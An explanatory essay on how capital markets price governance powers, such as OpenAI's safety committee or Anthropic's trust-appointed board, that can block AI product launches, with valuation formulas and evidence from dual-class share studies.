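# How capital markets price governance powers that can veto a firm's product launches

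## What is a launch veto, and how can its price be measured?

A launch veto is a power, held by someone other than a company's management, to delay, restrict or stop the release of a product. Regulators can keep a drug or an aircraft off the market, but inside an ordinary company the managers decide when a product ships, and shareholders who disagree can do little except elect different directors. A few companies, most visibly developers of advanced artificial intelligence, have given a say in that decision to a body whose job is to protect some purpose other than profit. Investors in such a company would presumably pay less for their stake because someone else can hold back the revenue, but the size of that discount is hard to establish.

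OpenAI provides the clearest example of a launch veto. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a new model even if it has passed the company's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, the committee may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to a non-profit foundation that owns 26 percent of the business, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), so it must ignore the foundation's own losses from a delayed launch.

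A launch veto is the power of someone other than a firm's managers to block a product the managers want to ship. It gives investors a reason to worry beyond the common risk that managers will cancel or postpone a launch themselves. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and CBS News reported this as the company's own choice in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

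### Votes, money and the wedge

Economists divide an owner's rights into control rights, which are rights to make decisions (through votes, board appointments or vetoes), and cash-flow rights, which are rights to a share of the company's profits and sale value. Under "one share, one vote", each owner has the same share of the votes as of the cash-flow rights. The gap between a holder's two shares is called the wedge.

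Founders most often create a wedge between their share of the votes and their share of the equity through dual-class shares, where the company issues two or more classes of shares with different votes per share. Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues (2021) give an example in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs*. A founder owns ten shares with ten votes each and one ordinary share with one vote, while the public owns 99 ordinary shares. The founder has 101 of 200 votes, or 50.5 percent, but only 11 of 110 shares, or 10 percent, so the wedge is 40.5 percentage points. Some companies add a sunset clause, which ends the special votes after a set time or event.

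A launch veto can separate control from money more completely than this, since its holder need not own any shares. The usual data would miss this separation because researchers compute wedges from shareholdings. A committee that holds its power by contract casts no shareholder votes, so its measured wedge is zero. Even among shareholders, the measured wedge depends on whose votes are counted. At the restaurant chain Chipotle, which went public in 2006, the directors and officers had a negative wedge, so a study that looked only at them would have missed that McDonald's controlled the company.

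### Who can stop a launch

A mission lock is any legal arrangement that makes it hard for owners to abandon a company's stated purpose. Most mission locks give nobody a say over individual products, and some powers that could stop a product have nothing to do with protecting a mission. The main arrangements are easier to compare when ranked by how directly the holder can stop a launch.

The most direct form of launch veto is an explicit power to halt a release. The holder can stop the release without anyone else having to act. OpenAI's committee has this power.

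A power to elect or remove directors gives indirect control over launches. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a body of financially disinterested trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) appoints four of the seven directors and can remove them. To stop a model, the trustees would need directors willing to stop it, and the question would have to reach the board before the release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for deferring to the board on releases.

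The next type is the golden share, which is usually held by a state and carries a veto over specified decisions but little or no claim on profits. If those decisions include product releases, the golden share is an explicit power to halt. OpenAI's foundation holds a similar special class of stock. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets or create new shares that vote on directors. This requirement does not cover product releases, over which the foundation has power through its committee instead.

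Super-voting founder shares protect their holder's control, whatever the holder wants to do with it. A founder with a majority of the votes could withhold a dangerous product against the wishes of every outside investor, but could also launch it, and could change course without asking anyone. Where the founder also runs the company, as is common, this power belongs to management and falls outside the definition of a launch veto.

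Public benefit corporation (PBC) status is the weakest of the five. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct. The status permits a board to forgo profit, and it would give directors a justification if shareholders complained about a cancelled launch. But it gives nobody a veto, so the board can still launch the product if it prefers to.

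Trustees' power to replace the board may well cost investors more than a committee's power to hold back unsafe models, even though it controls launches less directly. The trustees can eventually change the chief executive, the strategy and the terms of a sale, while the committee can only block launches it considers unsafe.

For the same reason, the price found for one arrangement is weak evidence of the price of another. Research on ordinary share structures shows this. *One Share, One Vote* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007), a survey of that research, describes a study by Bennedsen and Nielsen of companies in 14 Western European countries. Wedges between votes and cash-flow rights were associated with the largest loss of value when they came from dual-class shares. The loss was smaller for pyramids, in which one company controls another that controls a third, and undetectable for cross-shareholdings.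 In a study of American companies by Villalonga and Amit, the results depended on how the wedge was calculated. When they measured it as votes minus cash-flow rights, dual-class shares lowered value and pyramids made no difference. When they used the ratio of the two, dual-class shares made no difference and pyramids raised value.

Economists usually explain the discount on founder-controlled companies by private benefits of control, such as perks or favourable deals with the controller's other businesses, which come at everyone else's expense. Trustees with no financial interest have much less to take, but they can delay or prevent sales. A discount estimated on founder-controlled companies therefore mostly reflects the risk that a controller will enrich himself, which a safety committee does not pose, and may leave out the risk of lost or delayed sales.

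### Four ways to measure the price

The governance discount is the amount by which a governance arrangement lowers a company's value. Nobody observes the same company both with and without the arrangement, so each method needs a substitute for the unobserved case.

An event study uses the company's own share price just before the news. It measures how far the price moves, beyond what the market explains, when news of the arrangement arrives. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the standard procedure. The researcher takes an estimation window, often the 120 or 250 trading days before the event, and fits a line that relates the share's daily return to the market's. That line predicts a normal return for the event day, and the difference is the abnormal return:

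abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average return on a day when the market is flat, and β is its sensitivity to the market. If α is zero, β is 1.2, and the market rises 1 percent on the day a company announces that an outside committee can block its products, the share's expected return is 1.2 percent. If the share falls 1.8 percent instead, the abnormal return is −3 percent, a loss of $3 billion for a company worth $100 billion.

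The $3 billion change may be due to chance. If the share's daily return typically differs from its predicted return by 2 percent (one standard deviation), a gap of at least 3 percent in either direction occurs by chance on about 13 days in every hundred. Researchers therefore average the gaps across companies. With 25 such companies, the standard error of the average falls to 0.4 percent, so an average drop of 3 percent would be easy to distinguish from chance. MacKinlay's demonstration uses 600 earnings announcements from 30 large companies. Announcements of launch vetoes are far rarer, and he warns that one or two firms can determine the result in a small sample.

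The event date matters as much as the sample. Ekkayokkaya, Paudyal and Sreesing (2023) insist in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* that it must be the day the market was surprised, because a change that investors expected is already in the price. A wrong date pushes the estimated effect towards zero and may even change its sign. Adams and Ferreira report two studies of American companies that switched to dual-class shares. The samples overlapped substantially, but one study found an abnormal return of −0.82 percent and the other +0.88 percent, possibly because the first mostly dated the event from the mailing of documents to shareholders and the second from the public announcement.

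Comparisons of Tobin's Q estimate what a company would be worth without a veto by looking at similar companies that don't have one. Tobin's Q is a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets. Replacement cost is rarely known, so researchers normally use the value of the assets in the company's accounts. Suppose two companies each have $10 billion of assets and differ only in that one has a veto. If the company without the veto is worth $20 billion and the other $18 billion, their Qs are 2.0 and 1.8, and the discount is 10 percent. Real studies use hundreds of companies and adjust statistically for size, growth and industry. An influential study of 1,301 East Asian companies, by Claessens and colleagues, found that a wedge (the gap between the largest shareholder's voting and ownership stakes) above 15.1 percentage points lowered the value of the other shareholders'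 equity by roughly 9 percent.

The weak point of Tobin's Q is its denominator, book value, which can omit assets that a company built through its own research. Bartlett and Partnoy (2020), in *The Misuse of Tobin's q*, argue that the ratio of market value to book value is not a valid measure of what a corporation is worth, and they include dual-class shares among the topics scholars have studied with this flawed measure. If the $20 billion company recorded only $8 billion of its $10 billion in real assets, because the other $2 billion was know-how from research that never entered the accounts, its Q would rise from 2.0 to 2.5 with no change in its governance or its worth. For an AI developer, whose most valuable assets are trained models and the people who make them, the distortion could be much larger than any plausible governance discount.

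A third source of evidence is the price gap between two classes of shares in the same company that pay the same dividends but carry different votes. If the voting share trades at $105 and the non-voting share at $100, the vote is worth 5 percent of the non-voting share's price. A related method uses sales of controlling stakes. A buyer who pays $130 a share for 40 percent of a company whose shares trade at $100 has paid a premium equal to 12 percent of the company's equity value. Dyck and Zingales studied 393 such sales in 39 countries and found an average premium of 14 percent, ranging from −4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil.

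These figures measure what control is worth to the person who has it, which can differ from the loss to everyone else. In a theoretical model without takeovers or a controlling shareholder, *The Voting Premium* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2026) shows that the price gap reflects only a large shareholder's net gain from buying one more vote. Once that shareholder has enough votes to decide the outcome, another vote is worth nothing to them and the gap falls to zero, even though votes still decide a great deal. The more basic difficulty with launch vetoes is that trustees do not sell their seats, so their power has no market price.

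Private companies have no public share price, so the price of a veto has to be measured from their investment contracts. Investors who dislike a veto can offer less for each share, or offer the same price and ask for better terms. One such term is participation, which lets an investor take its money back first and then share in what is left. For example, if an investor pays $20 million for 20 percent of a start-up, the start-up is valued at $100 million. If the company later sells for $60 million, the investor gets $12 million with ordinary shares. With participation, it gets $20 million plus a fifth of the remaining $40 million, or $28 million in all. The headline valuation is $100 million in both cases, so it would not reveal a governance discount made through better terms.

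In *Venture Capital Contracts*, Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg (2021) estimated the effects of such terms in start-ups' first financing rounds. They found that participation gives investors a larger fraction of the company's value and lowers its chance of success. Giving investors board seats has the same effects in the average start-up, about a third as strong, but in some deals it raises the chance of success. A full estimate of a veto's cost would have to add up the effects of all these terms, most of which are confidential.

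### Why the measurements mislead

Founders with more bargaining power obtain more control. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founders' wedges were wider when venture capital was plentiful in their industry. They also found that after 2006, when cloud computing made start-ups cheaper to run and founders less dependent on investors, companies in the affected industries became more likely to go public with founders in control. In the same data, companies with wider founders' wedges had a higher Tobin's Q, up to a point beyond which valuations fell. Aggarwal and colleagues take this to mean that investors will pay for a founder's vision until the wedge becomes extreme. They may be right, but companies in high demand among investors can both get a high price and dictate their governance, and that alone could produce the rising part of the curve.

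The error can be large enough to make a veto appear to raise a company's value when it lowers it. For example, a sought-after company might be worth $30 billion without a launch veto and $27 billion with one, while an ordinary rival with no veto is worth $20 billion. With the veto, the sought-after company is worth 35 percent more than its rival, even though the veto reduced the company's value by 10 percent.

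Selection bias can also make the discount look bigger than it is. Adams and Ferreira point out that founders with many good projects need cheap capital, and so may avoid arrangements that deter investors. Companies with poor prospects have less to lose from such arrangements, so control devices would cluster in companies that were already worth less. The best studies avoid selection bias by using changes that companies did not choose, such as the sudden death of an executive or a new state law on takeovers. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to create their safety bodies, so studying those bodies does not avoid the bias.

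An event study can't measure the cost of a veto that exists when a company first sells shares to the public, because the share price reflects the veto from the start. If a company would be worth $100 a share without the veto and is worth $90 with it, well-informed buyers pay $90 and then earn a normal return, so the study finds nothing. The founders and early investors bear the cost when they sell at $90. According to an early paper on dual-class shares that Adams and Ferreira quote, managers likewise pay for their discretion through a lower price when they sell.

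A veto should not lower a company's share price if investors are sure that nobody will use it. Suppose they see a 5 percent chance that a committee will ever stop an important product, and expect that stopping it would reduce the company's value by 8 percent. The discount should then be about 0.4 percent, far too small to detect at a single company whose share price moves by 2 percent a day. Voting rights seem to be priced in a similar way. Studies that Levit and colleagues cite found that the premium for them was largest around shareholder meetings, when there is something to vote on. A discount near zero may therefore mean that investors consider a veto harmless, or that they expect its holder to back down. A record of past use would help distinguish between these explanations. Fortune (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, declined to say whether it had ever halted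 a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

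## What should a veto cost investors in theory?

A launch veto costs investors money when its holder delays a profitable product, and saves them money when it stops a product that would have badly damaged the company. The veto lowers the company's value if the costs outweigh the savings over the company's life. A short formula gives the net effect for any assumptions about how often each case occurs.

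### A simple valuation

Suppose the holder uses the veto h times a year on average, and each use costs a fraction c of the company's value in lost or late sales. The expected cost is hc a year. Suppose the veto also prevents an average of q accidents a year, each of which would cost shareholders a fraction L of the company's value. The expected saving is qL a year.

Both effects recur every year, so investors need to convert them into a single sum today. A yearly amount that continues forever and grows with the company is worth the first year's amount divided by r, the return investors require minus the company's growth rate. If investors require 15 percent and the company grows by 5 percent a year, r is 10 percent. As a share of the company's value, the effect of the veto is therefore:

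value effect = (qL − hc) / r

Suppose a $100 billion company has a safety committee that blocks a launch once every five years (h = 0.2), and each block costs 2 percent of the company's value. The delays cost 0.4 percent a year. Without the committee, the company would have a serious accident once every 200 years (q = 0.5 percent) and lose 60 percent of its value, so prevention saves 0.3 percent a year. The net loss is 0.1 percent a year. Dividing that by 10 percent gives a discount of 1 percent, or $1 billion.

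If accidents are twice as likely, prevention saves 0.6 percent a year and the veto adds 2 percent to the company's value. Nobody can tell from experience whether an AI developer faces a disaster once a century or once every two centuries, so reasonable investors could disagree about whether to apply a discount for a veto at all.

The committee can benefit shareholders even if most of the launches it blocks would have been safe. An accident costs shareholders 30 times as much as a delay, so blocking a launch is worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above one in 30. In the first case the committee blocks 40 launches for every accident it prevents, which is slightly too many, while in the second it blocks 20, which is few enough to benefit shareholders.

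These results depend on the strong assumptions that the rates never change, that investors know them, and that managers would have launched every product the committee stops. The calculation also adds small yearly effects without compounding them, and uses the same r for the company with or without the veto.

### What the formula leaves out

L covers only shareholders' losses, which limited liability caps. Victims of an accident can claim the company's assets but not its shareholders' other wealth, so L cannot exceed 100 percent. If the $100 billion company caused $400 billion of harm and the courts held it liable for everything, its shareholders would lose $100 billion and the other $300 billion of harm would go uncompensated. Harm beyond the first $100 billion would not lower the share price any further.

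Lenders face a similar problem. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) describes Jensen and Meckling's argument that the owner of a heavily indebted company has a reason to gamble, because the owner keeps the winnings while the creditors bear much of the loss. Lenders can charge a higher interest rate for that risk, but the public cannot.

Because of the ceiling, investors and the public disagree about some launches. Stopping a launch at a cost to shareholders of $2 billion benefits them if the chance of the $400 billion accident is above one in 50. If the delay hurts only shareholders, the stop benefits society as a whole when the chance is above one in 200. A committee that protects the public would block launches with risks between those two thresholds, and investors would rightly see each of those stops as a loss. OpenAI's committee may not consider stockholders' financial interests on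 safety questions, which inclines it toward blocking such launches.

The cost of a delay also depends on rivals. If they wait too, the company loses a few months of sales, but if they launch, it may lose its customers for good. Suppose half of all stops cost 2 percent of the company's value and the other half, in which a rival takes the lead, cost 10 percent. The average cost is then 6 percent, and the discount in the first example grows from 1 percent to 9 percent. No other input is likely to matter as much, and studies of delayed launches are the best guide to it.

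Stopping a launch may also achieve less if a rival releases an equally dangerous product. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) consider two companies that sell identical goods and compete on price. If one adopts a cleaner but more expensive technology, it loses the market to the other, which may then do a lot of damage. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would do anyway.

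Competition can also reduce the profit a company gives up by acting responsibly, according to the same paper. Suppose a company can make 100 million units at $6 each with a dirty technology or $8 each with a clean one. If the units sell for $10, choosing the clean technology gives up $200 million of profit. If they sell for $7, the clean technology would lose money, so a company that refused to use the dirty one would close and give up only the $100 million it could have earned. By the same logic, a veto over a product costs investors little once rivals have driven its profits close to zero. Hart and Zingales add that managers and workers who want the company to survive may disagree.

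A delay also gives the company time to learn whether its product is safe. Suppose a new product would earn $10 billion if it is safe, but has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that would cost shareholders $50 billion. Launching now is worth $4 billion on average. If six months of testing costs $1 billion and is certain to reveal any flaw, waiting is worth $8 billion on average, because the company launches only if the product is safe. If the tests can't detect the flaw, waiting wastes $1 billion. A committee that can order good tests is therefore worth much more to investors than one that can only approve or reject a launch.

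### Who should have control?

In that example, managers who acted only for shareholders would wait even without a veto. A veto changes a company's value only if its holder would decide differently from the managers, which raises the question of who should decide.

Corporate finance theory usually holds that votes should belong to whoever bears the financial consequences. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's classic 1988 argument for one share, one vote concerns takeovers. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million under an honest buyer and $80 million under a dishonest one, who would also take $15 million for himself. If every share has a vote, the dishonest buyer must pay more than $100 million to outbid the honest one. The company is worth only $95 million to him, so he stays away. Now suppose half the shares carry all the votes. The honest buyer will pay up to $50 million for that half.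 The dishonest buyer can pay $51 million, receive shares worth $40 million, take his $15 million and make a profit of $4 million. The owners of the non-voting half lose $10 million compared with a sale to the honest buyer.

Harris and Raviv (1988), in *Corporate Governance*, also derived conditions under which one share, one vote is best for society, but found that an entrepreneur would still prefer to issue one security with all the votes and another with all the cash-flow rights. In their survey of the theory, *One Share - One Vote*, Burkart and Lee (2008) conclude that, in companies with many small shareholders, the result for takeovers holds only when several bidders compete. With a single bidder, non-voting shares can help a worthwhile takeover succeed.

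A safety committee has control without cash-flow rights, a split that Harris and Raviv describe, but a dishonest buyer cannot purchase its power. Investors have more reason to worry that they cannot remove a committee that uses its power badly. Burkart and Lee criticize priority shares, which let their holder appoint directors or veto a merger, because these shares protect managers from both takeovers and large shareholders. That criticism applies more to trustees who elect the board than to a committee that can only block products.

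Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton's 1992 model is closer to a launch veto, because it lets control depend on circumstances. Hart explains it with an entrepreneur who owns 10 percent of a project's cash flows and gets $100 of personal satisfaction from keeping it going. If closing the project would save $200, closing is better overall. An investor would close it, but the entrepreneur would carry on, because he would receive only $20 of the saving and lose the $100. If closing would save only $80, continuing is better, but the investor would still close the project. The contract should therefore give the investor control where maximising cash is roughly the right thing to do, and the entrepreneur control elsewhere, provided the investor still expects to recover the original investment. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that the model's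 main result needs an additional condition.

If harm to the public replaces the entrepreneur's satisfaction, the model supports a narrow veto. Investors' representatives would decide on ordinary launches, where profit is a reasonable guide, and a safety body would decide on the few that could do great harm.

Such an arrangement needs a trigger that both sides can observe. Hart describes a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies, where the triggers included earnings, net worth and approval of a product by the US Food and Drug Administration. Whether an AI model is dangerous is much harder to verify than whether earnings have fallen, so investors cannot be sure that a narrow power will stay narrow. The venture investors also gained control when a company did badly, whereas a safety veto would take control away from investors when the stakes were highest.

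In principle, bargaining could correct a bad allocation of control. When closing Hart's project would save $200, the investor could pay the entrepreneur anything between $80 and $180 to close it, and both would be better off. Investors cannot do this with trustees who are not allowed to accept money for a decision. The millions of people at risk from a product also cannot easily organize to pay a company to withhold it. This is a good argument for giving the veto to somebody who represents them, and also why investors should expect the veto to cost them something.

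### Why some investors might accept lower returns

Many shareholders care about more than money, but this need not affect the share price. Hart and Zingales imagine a company that can make $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage, or make $100 and cause none. A shareholder who gives a dollar of damage more than five-sixths of the weight of a dollar of profit would vote for the clean option. The same person would pay full price for shares in the dirty company, because in their model people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. If most shareholders vote for the clean option, the company is worth $100 instead of $150, a discount of a third that results from a policy most of its owners wanted. A governance discount therefore does not prove that a veto made shareholders worse off.

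Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2021), in *Sustainable investing in equilibrium*, assume instead that investors enjoy owning shares in "green" companies. These investors accept lower returns, which lowers the companies' cost of capital (the return they must offer to attract money) and raises their share prices. If enough investors felt the same way about companies with a safety veto, r would fall, which could offset the cost of delays. In the first example, r would have to fall by 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, to cancel the 1 percent discount.

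*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates that ethical investors actually have a far smaller effect. These investors hold less than 2 percent of US stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. Other investors will readily buy the shares they sell, because large portfolios of clean and dirty shares perform very similarly. The resulting change in the cost of capital is 0.44 basis points, which would recover less than a twentieth of the 1 percent discount. The paper also finds that share prices hardly moved when companies joined or left the index followed by the largest social index fund.

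The result depends heavily on how many investors care. *Sustainable Investing*, a review of the field by Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024), includes a different model that gives 0.49 basis points with the same inputs. If half of all investors avoided the dirty companies, the figure would be 24 basis points. By that formula, about 30 percent of investors, measured by wealth, would have to avoid companies without a veto to produce the 10 basis points in the example. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that ethical investors would need more than 80 percent of the market to significantly affect a company's investment decisions, but that is harder than cancelling a small discount.

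Private companies raise money from far fewer investors, so those investors' tastes could matter more. Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) estimate in *Impact investing* that venture capital investors accept returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points a year lower from funds that also pursue a social goal. An investor who requires 12.5 percent a year instead of 15 will pay about a quarter more today for a payment due in ten years. That could outweigh even the 9 percent discount, as long as the company can raise all its money from such investors. Once it also needs money from ordinary investors, they will set the share price.

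Investors who own a little of every company have a financial reason to want a veto. Suppose the accident that costs the AI company's shareholders $100 billion also costs other listed companies $100 billion, and a committee blocks a launch that had a 1.5 percent chance of causing it. The AI company loses $2 billion from the delay and avoids an expected loss of $1.5 billion, so its value falls by $0.5 billion. The other companies avoid an expected loss of $1.5 billion. An index fund that owns all of them gains overall, so it should vote for the veto.

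The AI company's share price still falls, because a buyer of its shares gets only that company's profits, and the veto protects other companies whether or not their owners hold shares in the AI company. Diversified ownership may therefore make a veto easier to adopt without reducing the discount. One drawback, which Hart and Zingales mention, is that managers who maximise the combined value of several companies may exploit their joint monopoly power. A fund that owns every AI developer might welcome a delay because it weakens competition.

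### Can a veto pay for itself by building trust?

A veto might also raise profits. Customers cannot easily check whether an AI model is safe, and may pay more if someone with no stake in the profits can stop an unsafe one. Researchers who worry about the technology might work for the company for less, and regulators might demand fewer checks. In the first example, the company would need only $100 million a year in extra profit, 0.1 percent of its value, to eliminate the discount.

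Economists have used similar reasoning to explain why non-profits exist. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, argue that even a completely selfish entrepreneur may choose non-profit status, because it weakens the incentive to exploit customers, employees and donors later. An early draft of the paper on investors' tastes, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2020), describes a related model by Albuquerque, Koskinen and Zhang. In that model, responsible investments make customers more loyal, which lets the company charge more and makes it less risky and more valuable.

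A promise earns this reward only if people expect it to bind. Suppose customers would pay an extra $200 million a year for a veto they fully trusted, but see only a one-in-four chance that the committee would stand up to management, so they pay an extra $50 million. If the committee is determined to use its power, investors bear the full $100 million net cost and recover only $50 million. Investors therefore lose money on a strict committee that nobody believes in, and confidential proceedings like those of OpenAI's committee make it hard for customers to learn how strict it is.

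Owners also have a reason to break the promise once they have benefited from it. In Hart and Zingales's example, a buyer could offer $120 for the clean company worth $100, switch it to the dirty technology and own a company worth $150. Shareholders who would have voted against the switch may sell anyway, since each assumes that their own sale will make no difference. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They note that takeover defences and court rulings have made such bids much harder in the United States. A veto held by an outside body can survive a change of owner, so it offers better protection than the goodwill of current shareholders.

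A mission statement alone would probably not bind a board, because courts rarely overrule a board's business decisions. Letting like-minded directors choose their own successors has worked well in charitable foundations, but in a company it can also keep incompetent managers in place. A veto that investors cannot remove gives customers the most assurance but also poses the greatest risk to investors.

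## Do dual-class shares lower a company's value?

Dual-class shares are a common way to give somebody power that investors cannot take back. On average, American companies with dual-class shares are worth less, relative to their assets, than companies with a single class. But young dual-class companies are worth more than single-class companies of similar age, industry and size, and this advantage turns into a discount about seven years after listing. Nobody has firmly established that dual-class shares cause either difference.

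Founders have increasingly adopted dual-class shares. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) find that the proportion of newly listed American companies with unequal votes rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, it raised more than $85 billion, and Elon Musk kept over 80 percent of the votes with about 42 percent of the cash-flow rights.

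### How a small stake keeps a majority

Suppose each founder share carries ten votes and each public share carries one. A founder who owns a fraction s of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, has this share of the votes:

founder's votes = 10s / (10s + 1 − s)

The founder has a majority of the votes whenever 10s is greater than 1 − s, which is true for any stake above one-eleventh of the company (9.1 percent). A company can therefore sell a lot of new stock before its founder loses control. In the table, the founder keeps 30 million ten-vote shares while the company sells more and more one-vote shares to pay for its growth.

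| Total shares | Founder's cash-flow rights | Founder's votes | Founder's part of a $100 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 30% | 81% | $30 million |
| 200 million | 15% | 64% | $15 million |
| 300 million | 10% | 53% | $10 million |

The founder's incentives get worse as his stake shrinks. Suppose he values the pleasure of owning a film studio at $20 million, but the company would have to pay $100 million more than the studio is worth. If he owns 30 percent of the company, his share of the loss is $30 million, so he doesn't buy it. If he owns 15 percent, his share is only $15 million, so he buys it, and the other shareholders don't have the votes to stop him.

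The three founders of the retailer Finish Line kept a majority of the votes even as share sales diluted their stake. After listing in 1992, the company sold one-vote shares three more times to open roughly 400 stores. *What's in a vote?* (Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, 2008) reports that the founders ended up with 12.8 percent of the cash-flow rights and 57.9 percent of the votes.

### Is it the votes or the small stake?

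In an ordinary company, a manager who buys more shares gets both more votes and more of the profits, so researchers cannot tell which affects the company's value. Dual-class companies separate voting power from the right to profits. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) compiles a comprehensive list of US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the cash-flow rights. Tobin's Q was higher when insiders had more of the cash-flow rights and lower when they had more of the votes.

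To test whether this was cause and effect, Gompers and his co-authors looked for characteristics that made a company more likely to adopt dual-class shares but didn't affect its value in any other way. The best predictor was being named after a person. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this works, because such a company is more likely to have a founder or family involved, which affects its value directly. In the tests by Gompers and his co-authors, the effect of votes lost almost all its statistical significance, while the effect of cash-flow rights generally survived. The firmest result is therefore that companies are worth more when the people in control own more of them, and the evidence that votes do harm by themselves is weaker.

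Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list to find out where the money goes. For 503 companies between 1995 and 2003, they divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the cash-flow rights, and asked what happened as that ratio rose. The average was a little above 2, and a typical difference between companies (one standard deviation) was between 1.5 and 2. A rise of that size had these effects:

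- An extra dollar of cash in the company was worth 8 cents less to shareholders, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it.
- The chief executive earned about $1.05 million more a year, in a sample where median pay was $1.68 million.
- When the company announced an acquisition, its shares did about 1 percentage point worse over five days.

Controllers at companies with high ratios were also less likely to abandon acquisitions that investors disliked. Masulis and colleagues estimate that these companies abandoned only 0.6 percent of the acquisitions investors liked least, compared with 9.3 percent at companies with low ratios. Large investments in plant and equipment added less to shareholder value where the ratio was high.

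However, the ratio rises both when insiders gain votes and when they sell shares, so it does not separate the two causes. An insider with 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the cash-flow rights has a ratio of 1.5. If he sells half his cash-flow rights and keeps his votes, the ratio doubles to 3. The waste that Masulis and his co-authors found may therefore come from controllers owning too little, as in the film studio example, with their votes only making it possible.

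### Do founders pay for control when they list?

Smart and his co-authors followed 2,622 companies that listed in the United States between 1990 and 1998, of which 253 had dual-class shares. The dual-class companies' shares traded at lower prices relative to earnings, both at listing and in each of the next five years. Yet their profits and share returns were not abnormally low. Investors seem to have paid less for the shares to allow for the founders' control, so the sellers bore the cost, as theory predicts.

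During those five years, 37 of the companies unified their shares, converting them all into a single class with equal votes. Their share prices rose by 5 to 6 percent more than market movements would explain. Smart and colleagues think the true gain was larger, since many insiders gave up their special shares gradually and without an announcement. But they concede that insiders may unify shares when they expect good results, so investors may have been responding partly to the prospect of higher profits.

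Later research has cast doubt on the discount at listing. Dual-class companies in the 1990s were often subsidiaries that a parent company had listed while keeping control, and few were technology companies run by their founders. They were also larger and older than other newly listed companies, which makes a simple comparison misleading.

### Young companies and old ones

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, started from 695 dual-class companies that listed in the United States between 1980 and 2019. They paired 563 of these with single-class companies in the same industry that had listed within two years of them, had between half and twice their assets, and were about as profitable.

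Across all companies, the dual-class ones had lower average valuations at every age. Among the pairs, the dual-class companies started out more valuable, with an average Q of 3.20 at the end of the listing year, 14 percent above their partners' 2.81. After adjustment for other differences, the premium fell to about 0.1 in Q by the fifth and sixth years, then became a discount that settled at about 0.2, or a tenth of the value of a company with a Q of 2. The timing is uncertain, because the discount appeared only from the ninth year in two of the three robustness checks.

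Founders account for much of the early premium. At listing, dual-class companies with a founder in a top job had a Q about 0.7 higher than single-class companies without one. In single-class companies, having a founder in a top job added almost nothing to Q. Over the first six years, only founders aged 49 or under had a clear effect, which fits the idea that investors pay to protect a young founder's plans.

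Other research also finds that investors view dual-class shares less favorably in mature companies than in young ones. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Kim and Michaely of 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Share prices rose by about 3.5 percent when young companies switched to dual-class shares, but fell when mature companies did. When companies unified their shares into a single class, prices rose by 4.4 percent for mature companies and did not move for young ones.

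Companies chose all of those changes, but in Belgium in the 1930s the authorities imposed them. The stock exchange began printing asterisks beside dual-class companies' names to shame them, and in 1934 parliament abolished the structure. Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025), whose study Adams and Ferreira also report, compared companies founded with dual-class shares with those that adopted them later. The late adopters' shares fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose on abolition, while the early adopters' shares did not react to the asterisks and fell slightly on abolition. This is better evidence of cause than most, but the law affected every company on the same day, so the results contain less independent information than the number of companies suggests. It is also unclear how closely late adopters in pre-war Belgium resemble mature American technology companies.

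### Why does the premium disappear?

One possible reason dual-class companies lose value relative to single-class companies as they age is that founders sell shares but keep their votes. Cremers and his co-authors found that the average gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity grew from 14.7 to 22.7 percentage points over the eight years after listing. By the seventh and eighth years, dual-class companies whose gap had widened had seen their Tobin's Q fall by about 0.5 relative to single-class companies. The fall was about 0.2 for those whose gap had not widened, which could have been chance.

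Fashion may also explain the premium, since the investor demand that lets founders keep control could inflate the share price for a few years. Cremers and his co-authors found that sales grew at almost the same rate in both groups over the first three years (41.9 percent a year against 39.9 percent), so better growth prospects do not seem to explain the premium, but investors' overexcitement still might. They argue that fashion alone would not explain why companies with a widening wedge did worst. This is a reasonable argument, but a founder who expects trouble may sell shares early, which would widen the wedge just before the price fell.

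There is little evidence that founders lower the value of dual-class companies by staying too long. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in work that Adams and Ferreira summarize, compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The median chief executive stayed for 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. But boards replaced chief executives at nearly the same rate in both groups, about 7 percent a year. The whole difference came from takeovers. Acquirers took over 32 percent of the single-class companies and only 16 percent of the dual-class ones.

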